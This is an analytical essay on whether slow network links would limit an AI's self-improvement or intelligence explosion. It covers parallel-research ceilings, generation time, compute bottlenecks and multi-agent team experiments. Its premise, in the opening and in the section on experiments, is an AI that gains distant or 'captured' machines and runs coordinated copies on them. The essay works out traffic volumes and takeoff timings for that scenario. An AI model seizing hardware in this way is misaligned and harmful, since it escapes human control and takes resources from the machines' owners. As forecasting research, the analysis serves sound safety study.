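A model with 100 billion parameters fits in one server, so an AI that gains distant machines can run a whole copy at each site instead of splitting one copy across them. The copies can send one another messages, as researchers on different continents do. Commenters on LessWrong suggested this in 2012, saying that an AI could become a civilisation. Each copy would think at the full speed of its own site, and only finished messages would cross the slow links.

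### The traffic between a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are each working through a long task, and each sends a 10-kilobyte report (about 1,700 words) to all the others every hour. That makes roughly a million deliveries and 10 gigabytes an hour, or 22 megabits per second in total, which one 100-megabit home connection could carry. Each copy receives 22 kilobits per second, which an old telephone modem could handle. A 50-millisecond delay hardly matters for an hourly report, and the sender can resend a lost packet within a fraction of a second.

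Reading the reports is much harder than sending them. At about four characters per token, each agent receives 2.5 million tokens an hour, as much text as 19 novels. A model reads faster than it writes, but reading still occupies chips that could be doing research. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a list price of $0.25 per million tokens read by Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. At that price, each hour of reading for 1,000 agents costs $625, compared with about $1,500 for the chips to run them. With 10,000 agents, the chips would cost ten times as much, but the reading would cost a hundred times as much, or $62,500 an hour.

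The agents' capacity to read messages therefore runs out long before the network's capacity to carry them. Agents can conserve that capacity by reading less. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents shared a forum where each post had a title of at most 120 characters, and they opened only the posts that looked useful. A thousand such titles come to about 30,000 tokens. However, an agent that reads this way may skip a report it needs.

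Copies of an AI can also share what they have learned by sending each other their parameters. People cannot transfer the contents of one brain directly to another, and *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces language, teaching and scientific journals to this inability. If one copy improved its own 100 billion parameters, it could send all 100 gigabytes of them to another site in two seconds over a 400-gigabit link, or in a little over two hours over a 100-megabit connection. Merging what two copies have learned separately is harder than replacing one with the other, although local-update training does a version of it.

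### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Even if a million copies of an AI can communicate easily, they may not make progress a million times faster, or even a thousand times. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

He starts by distinguishing making goods from making discoveries. Twice as many workers, machines and materials can produce at least twice as many cars, because the second set can repeat what the first does. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks that people or AIs can do at the same time, and then combine the results.

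The standard growth models that economists apply to automated research assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelisation technology, and another of his examples is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. The parallelisation technology available at any moment limits how much research effort can be useful.

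AI research has such a ceiling for two reasons. First, training runs and experiments contain steps that must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any one of them. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and choose promising directions. They cannot avoid these limits by trying everything at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a store large enough to hold them all would be too big for light to cross in the age of the universe.

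None of this depends on slow links. A million copies in one building with a perfect network would still face the ceiling.

### Three cases

In the usual argument for an intelligence explosion, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Progress also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Economists judge which effect is stronger from history. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort that produced it, the loop should accelerate once AI does the research. Trammell thinks that this evidence is no longer enough, because the result also depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

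- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual conclusion holds.
- If it outpaces the technological frontier but lags behind the growth of research inputs, there is still an explosion, though a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

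A simplified model, with illustrative numbers that are not Trammell's, gives a sense of the differences. Let *A* be the level of technology, measured so that doubling it makes further progress twice as hard. Let *R* be the research inputs and *P* the most research that current methods can use at once. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* · min(*R*, *P*) / *A*

Suppose *R* grows as *A*², all three quantities start at 1, and technology initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year (*c* = 1).

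| Ceiling on parallel research | Growth rate after a 100-fold rise | Time to rise 100-fold | Further time to rise a million-fold in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps up with research inputs (*P* = *A*²) | 100 times the initial rate | 12 months | 4 days |
| Rises more slowly (*P* = *A*^1.5) | 10 times the initial rate | 22 months | 10 weeks |
| Only keeps up with the frontier (*P* = *A*) | the initial rate | 4.6 years | 9 years |

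No real process would follow these curves all the way up, but they show how strongly the result depends on *P*. The middle row still describes a hard takeoff, since most of the rise happens within weeks, but the bottom row does not.

Trammell grants that AI researchers have several advantages over human ones. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from people to AIs might suddenly raise the limit a great deal. Copies will presumably not leave to found rival companies. Each copy can also improve as a researcher much faster than a person could. Developers might eventually make copies more varied in their thinking than any human team, though today's copies have highly correlated biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

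He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but doesn't estimate how fast the ceiling will rise. To find out, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. Fixing the problem and the period would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers could see at what size extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The longer paper behind the report also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. Many agents could have found these simultaneously if they work independently of one another, but someone probably had to find them in order if each works only in combination with earlier ones.

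### More copies or better ones

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the returns from faster minds and from a larger population of minds as separate questions. The distinction matters here because Trammell's ceiling applies mainly to population.

Yudkowsky describes three views of what happens when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself. In the most pessimistic view, the return on an amount of work *w* grows only as log(*w*). A million units of work return about 14 units, and adding those 14 raises the next return by only about 0.00001, so the process stalls almost at once. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would then achieve only logarithmically more than one von Neumann. In a middle view, which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson, AIs gradually speed up an economy that keeps growing exponentially. This view is close to Trammell's last case.

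Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion relies on larger brains, faster processors and better low-level algorithms, all of which an AI could pursue without adding more copies of itself. Trammell's ceiling on useful copies would therefore leave much of the argument intact, as he acknowledges when he lists smarter copies as a separate route to faster progress. But a faster mind would still have to wait for its training runs to finish.

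Separate copies of an AI can work very well over slow links, but adding more copies eventually stops helping. A larger or faster single mind avoids that problem, but its parts have to be close together. An AI that has only scattered machines can therefore add copies easily, but making a single mind larger or faster is much harder.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Loosemore and Goertzel assumed in 2011 that separate AIs could pursue separate parts of research. Since late 2025, several groups have tested how much agents gain by cooperating on smaller tasks.

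*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Each team had the same total token budget as a single agent. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent, because the members could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, all four kinds of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting needed doing. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

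The number of reasoning turns rose much faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for one agent to a projected 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent can therefore do little reasoning. An AI that added hardware along with copies would not face this restriction, so its losses would probably be smaller.

Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum but had no contact with other teams. Every agent had its own computing resources and up to 12 hours. The study used 12 automatically scored tasks, several of which resembled real AI research, such as writing faster programs for AI chips. In both arrangements, only the best result counted.

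| Task | One agent, average | One team of ten, average | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof (% filled) | 3.5 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying points in a network (out of 100) | 52.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Speeding up one layer of a language model (runs per millisecond) | 7.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Speeding up text generation (tokens per millisecond) | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

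The ten teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the last task in the table, almost every attempt failed, so agents had little to share.

Separate copies did badly because the best score rises slowly as attempts are added. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts is on average *μ* + *a*·*σ*, where *a* depends only on *N*. It is 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for a hundred and about 4.9 for a million. The best of a million copies that never communicate would therefore beat the average by only about twice as much as the best of a hundred. Real scores often have a ceiling, which makes extra attempts even less useful. Teams instead raised the average, by 2.3 standard deviations on the network task.

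Results did not keep improving as teams grew. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one team of 100, ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%, and the single team scored lower with 100 members than with 64. This decline is less certain than the advantage of small teams over lone agents, because the researchers ran each task only once or twice at those sizes and the forum's index did not show the largest teams every old post.

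An AI running at scattered sites could easily adopt the winning arrangement by putting one team at each site, so that only finished solutions had to cross the slow links. Traffic was tiny even within teams. In 707 runs, the Qwen agents wrote 166,831 posts. If every post had been the maximum 64,000 characters long, a 100-megabit connection could still have carried one copy of all of them in under 15 minutes. The arrangement depends on a reliable way to choose the best solution. Programs are easy to compare by speed, but it is hard to judge which line of research to spend the next month on.

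A better model sometimes outperformed a team. On the same budget as five agents running OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6-sol, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks and lost on the other four. When the researchers repeated the comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained little on tasks the model already did well alone.

Two studies come close to the experiment that Trammell proposed, because both used nanochat, another small program for training language models. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four parallel agents brought no gain on nanochat, although they beat a single agent by 21% on a programming contest problem. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents organised themselves into teams for the model's architecture, training schedule and optimiser. They found seven improvements in different areas, which the paper credits to parallel exploration. Dividing the research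 by area may explain the better result, but the two systems also differed in other ways. Neither study tested the large populations of agents that Trammell has in mind.

Using many copies can also speed up physical experiments. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested ideas for controlling a robot on its own machine, and the agents copied and merged one another's successful code. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable method.

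Other studies found drawbacks to adding agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) increased a group from 10 to 20 agents. Most models completed more tasks in total, but a measure of their efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as the reading does in the thousand-agent example. Accuracy on logic and abstract algebra fell by 27.45% when the number of Llama 3.1 70B agents rose from one to eight.

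In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight, but total token use rose with every increase in group size. They did not compare software quality across group sizes, so the results do not show which size produced the best software.

### What held the larger teams back

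Network delay contributed almost nothing to the losses. The median time between a post and an agent's response to it was 13 minutes for the Qwen agents and 48 minutes for the DeepSeek agents. A network round trip between continents takes about a tenth of a second, so even the shorter gap is about 7,800 times as long. The agents decided when to check the forum, and nothing alerted them to new posts.

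Waiting for a busy agent did lower scores. Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which one agent, the manager, assigned all the work and the others could communicate only through it. On a task to locate the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten such teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. The workers spent time waiting for instructions, and a faster network would not have helped them.

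Duplicated work is a better-supported explanation for the decline in large teams. In one nine-agent run on the pollution task, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine agents finished with the same score. Agents often announced which settings they would try next, to avoid overlap, but in the two runs where the researchers could check, a third of these announcements named settings that a teammate had already tried. *Athanor* (2026), which had a team of agents do further training on language models, also reports that the whole team converged on one collection of training data. Wang and colleagues plausibly blame copying for their largest teams' poor results, but they did not test this by preventing agents from copying.

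The evidence on correlated errors is weaker. Kim and colleagues report that agents working without contact amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. Those figures estimate extra work in the agents' records. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, and error amplification did not by itself predict performance once the analysis included other factors. Mixing different models should help if shared blind spots are the main problem. In a small test, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams without one scored 2 points higher. Because the mixed teams also contained weaker models, the test provides little evidence about Trammell's hope for more varied copies.

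If copying is the main problem, slow links between groups could even help. Wang and colleagues cite research on human groups in which constant communication spread good solutions quickly but ended the search for better ones too early, while separate subgroups kept more variety. Sites that exchanged results once a day would have time to develop different ideas before seeing one another's.

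## How much would communication slow the whole self-improvement loop?

A slow network might make one kind of work take a hundred times longer and still hardly delay a takeoff, if that work takes up only a small part of each round of improvement. The critics' argument therefore depends heavily on its last premise, that waiting for messages takes a long time compared with everything else the AI has to do.

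### One round of improvement

A round of self-improvement has five stages. The AI thinks of possible changes, tries them in experiments, trains a new model with the changes that worked, tests it, and sends it to the machines that will run it. The new model then starts the next round.

Suppose the new model has a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they make a 2-terabyte file. The table estimates how much data an AI working at several sites would send between them at each stage. The amounts are illustrative, not measurements from a real laboratory.

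| Stage | What passes between sites | Sending time at 1 Gbit/s | Sending time at 400 Gbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | hourly reports among 1,000 copies, 10 GB an hour | 80 seconds per hour | 0.2 seconds per hour |
| Experiments | training data for a new site, 40 TB | 3.7 days | 13 minutes |
| Training | 200 exchanges of compressed updates, 1 TB each | 18.5 days | 67 minutes |
| Testing | questions, answers and scores, 10 GB | 80 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
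| Distribution | the new model, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 40 seconds |

The training row assumes local-update training with 4 bits per parameter. Delays between chips inside each site also slow thinking and training, but the times for those stages already include them.

Most of this traffic need not cause delays. A site can receive the training data once, in advance, and the copies can keep working while their reports are in transit. Sites can also train while they exchange fragments of the model, so 18.5 days of sending could fit within a training run of three weeks or more.

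Distribution is harder to overlap with other work, because nobody can send a finished model before it exists. The sites that trained it have a copy after their last exchange, but any other site has to wait. If one site sent a separate copy to each of 1,000 others over a single 1-gigabit-per-second link, the transfers would take half a year. If every site instead passed on pieces of the file as they arrived, all of them could have the model in little more than 4.4 hours.

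### Generation time

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip around the loop takes. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that generation time largely determines how explosive self-improvement can be, although the usual models leave it out.

Those models treat improvement as continuous. If *A* is the AI's ability, a common choice is

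dA/dt = *k*·*A*^*r*

This gives Yudkowsky's exponential when *r* = 1, but with any larger *r*, ability reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if *r* is 2 and both *k* and the starting ability are 1, then *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinite at time 1. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a literal infinity, and he takes it as a sign that some other limit must take over first.

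Real improvement comes in steps, since an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. Ord therefore counts rounds. If *Aₙ* is the ability after *n* rounds and *Tₙ* is the length of round *n*, then

*Aₙ₊₁* = *Aₙ* + f(*Aₙ*), and round *n* ends at time *tₙ* = *T₁* + *T₂* + … + *Tₙ*

Suppose every round takes at least some fixed time *T*min. By time *t* the AI has finished at most *t*/*T*min rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large those amounts are. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap.

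Ability can still grow extremely fast even if each generation takes some minimum time. If each round adds *A*², as in the continuous example, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five rounds, and passes ten trillion in the sixth. With rounds of one hour, this would take six hours.

Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Rounds that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take one year altogether, so adding one unit of ability per round is enough to reach infinity by the end of that year. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shorten too slowly for their total to be finite, so ability can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gains are.

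Ord thinks generation time is likely to have a floor in practice. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the tools and instructions around a fixed model, are very short, but he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Once generation time stops falling, ability grows linearly if each generation adds a fixed amount, and exponentially if each adds a fixed percentage. He finds the exponential case plausible. Progress would then speed up from a human pace to a machine pace, continue at that rate for a while, and level off as the AI approached some limit on ability.

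### A floor set by the network

Ord does not discuss computer networks, so applying his result to them is an inference. If every round requires some communication that cannot overlap with other work, each generation must take at least as long as that communication. Communication alone would then rule out growth to infinity.

Slow communication would limit the self-improvement loop, but only slightly. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If every round also included three hours of communication, speed would never become infinite. But after about 20 rounds, each doubling would take little more than three hours, and computers would be getting almost 256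 times faster every day.

A more ordinary example is a round that takes 30 days, or 720 hours, of which three hours are unavoidable communication. If the AI speeds up everything else by a factor *s*, then

length of a round = 3 hours + 717 hours/*s*

A tenfold speed-up cuts the round to about 75 hours, a hundredfold one to 10 hours, and a thousandfold one to 3.7 hours. Extra machines cannot shorten the three hours of communication, so by Amdahl's law the round can become at most 240 times shorter.

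Whether a three-hour floor prevents a hard takeoff depends on how many rounds the takeoff needs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought offers a rough threshold of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so an algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result doubles effective compute. A 100,000-fold rise takes about 17 doublings.

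In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better software alone could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or some 44 doublings. Their estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, because it is partly based on a comparison with how much computing a human brain does in a lifetime of learning.

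The next table assumes one doubling per round and no time spent on anything except communication. Its last two columns therefore show the shortest times the network would allow, not forecasts.

| Unavoidable communication per round | Greatest shortening of a 30-day round | 17 rounds | 44 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 seconds (2 TB at 400 Gbit/s) | 64,800-fold | 11 minutes | 29 minutes |
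| 3 hours | 240-fold | 2 days | 5.5 days |
| 4.4 hours (2 TB at 1 Gbit/s) | 162-fold | 3 days | 8 days |
| 44 hours (2 TB at 100 Mbit/s) | 16-fold | 31 days | 81 days |
| 1 week | 4.3-fold | 4 months | 10 months |

If the machines communicate over private fibre, the delay rules out almost no takeoff speed. Three hours of communication per round would rule out a takeoff within an afternoon but not one within a week. An AI that had to send its whole model over ordinary home connections every round could not take off in days, but it could in a month or two. Communication would have to take about a week per round to rule out a takeoff in weeks, and even then the 17 rounds would fit within four months.

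These results depend on how much each round raises effective compute. If each round raised it by only 10%, a 100,000-fold rise would need 121 rounds, which would take at least 15 days with the three-hour floor and seven months with the 44-hour one. If each round raised it tenfold, five rounds would be enough, and they could take as little as nine days over home connections.

The minimum time needed to send the model can also change. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits would cut it from 44 hours to 11, and an AI that changed only part of its model could send just that part. Larger models would take longer to send. An AI that stayed within a single site would not need to send its model over a slow link, so this minimum would not apply.

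### Retraining and other delays

Researchers who study takeoff speed usually worry about other delays. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list four sources of friction: diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses shortages of human labour and of computing power to run experiments and to train and run models, and neither paper lists network delay.

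One explanation is that these researchers have companies with large data centres in mind. Another is that the effects of a poor network appear as a shortage of computing power. If machines spend a third of their time waiting for data, their owner in effect has a third less computing power, and a training run on them takes longer.

The clearest example of a delay in the loop is training a new model from scratch, which takes about three months for the most advanced models. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examined whether this would prevent an intelligence explosion. Retraining, like communication, adds a delay to every round, so his results give a sense of how long a delay must be to matter.

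Davidson first estimated that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double six times, because developers would have to use one doubling to shorten the training run instead of making the model smarter. Acceleration would therefore take only about 20% longer. This assumes that training runs get shorter as research speeds up, and that developers can split the training across enough chips to shorten them.

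Davidson then tried a harsher assumption, in which a training run still takes 100 days when AI takes over the research. In a simple spreadsheet model, the explosion took about 16 months instead of five. With an initial run of 30 days, it took ten months. So a delay that starts at a month roughly doubled the length of the takeoff, and a three-hour delay is 1/240 as long as a month. The comparison is loose, since training runs get shorter during the explosion and communication delays might not, but it suggests that a few hours per round would matter only near the end of a very fast takeoff.

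He also notes that developers can improve a model after its initial training without retraining it from scratch. Such improvements would avoid much of the wait for training and could also reduce traffic if they changed only a small part of the model.

### Computing power for experiments

Davidson considers a shortage of computing power the best objection to a software-driven explosion. AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and a million brilliant researchers with no chips could run none. To put a number on this, he used a standard formula from economics. Let *L* be the amount of research work, *K* the computing power available for it, and both equal 1 today. Then

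pace of progress = (½·*K*^*ρ* + ½·*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative, a fixed amount of either input limits the pace, however much the other grows. If *K* stays at 1 while *L*, the supply of AI researchers, grows without limit, *L*^*ρ* shrinks toward zero and the pace approaches 2^(−1/*ρ*). An estimate from American manufacturing, which Epoch AI used in an earlier argument, puts *ρ* at −0.4, so progress could become at most about six times faster. The limit is 32 times for *ρ* = −0.2 and about 100 times for *ρ* = −0.15.

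All of these limits are tighter than the 240-fold limit from three hours of communication. The next table combines them, assuming that the limit on the pace restricts how much the AI can shorten everything in a 30-day round except communication.

| Greatest speed-up of the other work | With 3 hours of communication | With 44 hours of communication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6-fold (*ρ* = −0.4) | 130-hour round, 2% of it communication | 164-hour round, 27% |
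| 32-fold (*ρ* = −0.2) | 25-hour round, 12% | 66-hour round, 68% |
| 100-fold (*ρ* = −0.15) | 10-hour round, 30% | 51-hour round, 87% |

If computing power is a severe bottleneck, a three-hour network delay barely matters. The network becomes the main obstacle only when connections are poor and the AI has sped up nearly everything else.

Davidson himself doubts the tighter limits. Economists estimated *ρ* in industries where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Their estimates also cover adding workers, not making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. He expects *ρ* to lie between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of computing power would hardly slow the early stages but might well slow later ones. Despite the bottleneck,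 he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise within a year at 10–40%. This is an informed guess, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could achieve, such as stopping failed experiments sooner.

Sceptics can reply that small experiments are not enough, because a technique that helps a small model may fail in a large one. Researchers therefore need some experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not reduce the share of compute these experiments need, because developers use the same algorithms to train bigger models. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer such experiments, as the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

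In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested both views using data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips as wages rose and computing became cheaper. Labour appeared to replace computing easily when they counted raw computing power, but it appeared unable to replace computing at all when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. The second result would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

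The test cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure.

There is some direct evidence that improvements in AI design can help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites tests in which the transformer's efficiency advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. If many improvements behave like this, an AI could not get their full benefit without more chips, however many ideas it had. Those tests used tiny models by current standards, and Epoch AI considers the overall effect on an intelligence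 explosion unclear.

This dispute also affects how much networks matter. If small experiments are enough, an AI could run them on scattered machines and collect a few megabytes of results from each. Captured computers would then relieve its worst bottleneck, and slow links would hardly reduce the benefit. If the AI needs experiments near the largest scale, each one resembles a full training run and requires powerful servers that can exchange updates. Training across eight sites lowers quality, so the same chips could run about a third fewer experiments of equal value, which would be a bigger loss to the AI than a few hours of waiting.

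Even with unlimited chips, the AI would have to run some experiments one after another, unless better parallelisation technology let it run them at the same time. If it ran 100 two-hour experiments in sequence at sites on different continents, the experiments would take more than eight days, while sending short results between sites would take less than a minute in total.

### Communication at the forecast speeds

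How much a given delay matters also depends on how fast the rest of the loop runs. Chan and colleagues estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. In their model of fully automated research, each further doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so after about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster and a doubling would take around two weeks. If each doubling were one round of the loop, three hours of communication would add less than 1% to it, and 44 hours would add about 13%.

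This estimate leaves out limits on computing power and data, and it relies on earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on how much progress additional research effort brings. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. He has also pointed out that progress only ten times faster than today's would be dangerous, since it would fit a decade of advances into a year. A network delay of a few hours per round would do almost nothing to prevent a speedup of that size.

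A takeoff that depended on new hardware would be even less sensitive to slow communication. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that putting a new chip technology into production and printing enough chips takes many months, and that building new factories takes years. It also suggests a theoretical top speed for AI progress of about 100 times the recent rate, with effective compute doubling every day or so. At that speed, adding three hours of communication to each doubling would lengthen it by about an eighth, and adding 44 hours would make it nearly three times as long.
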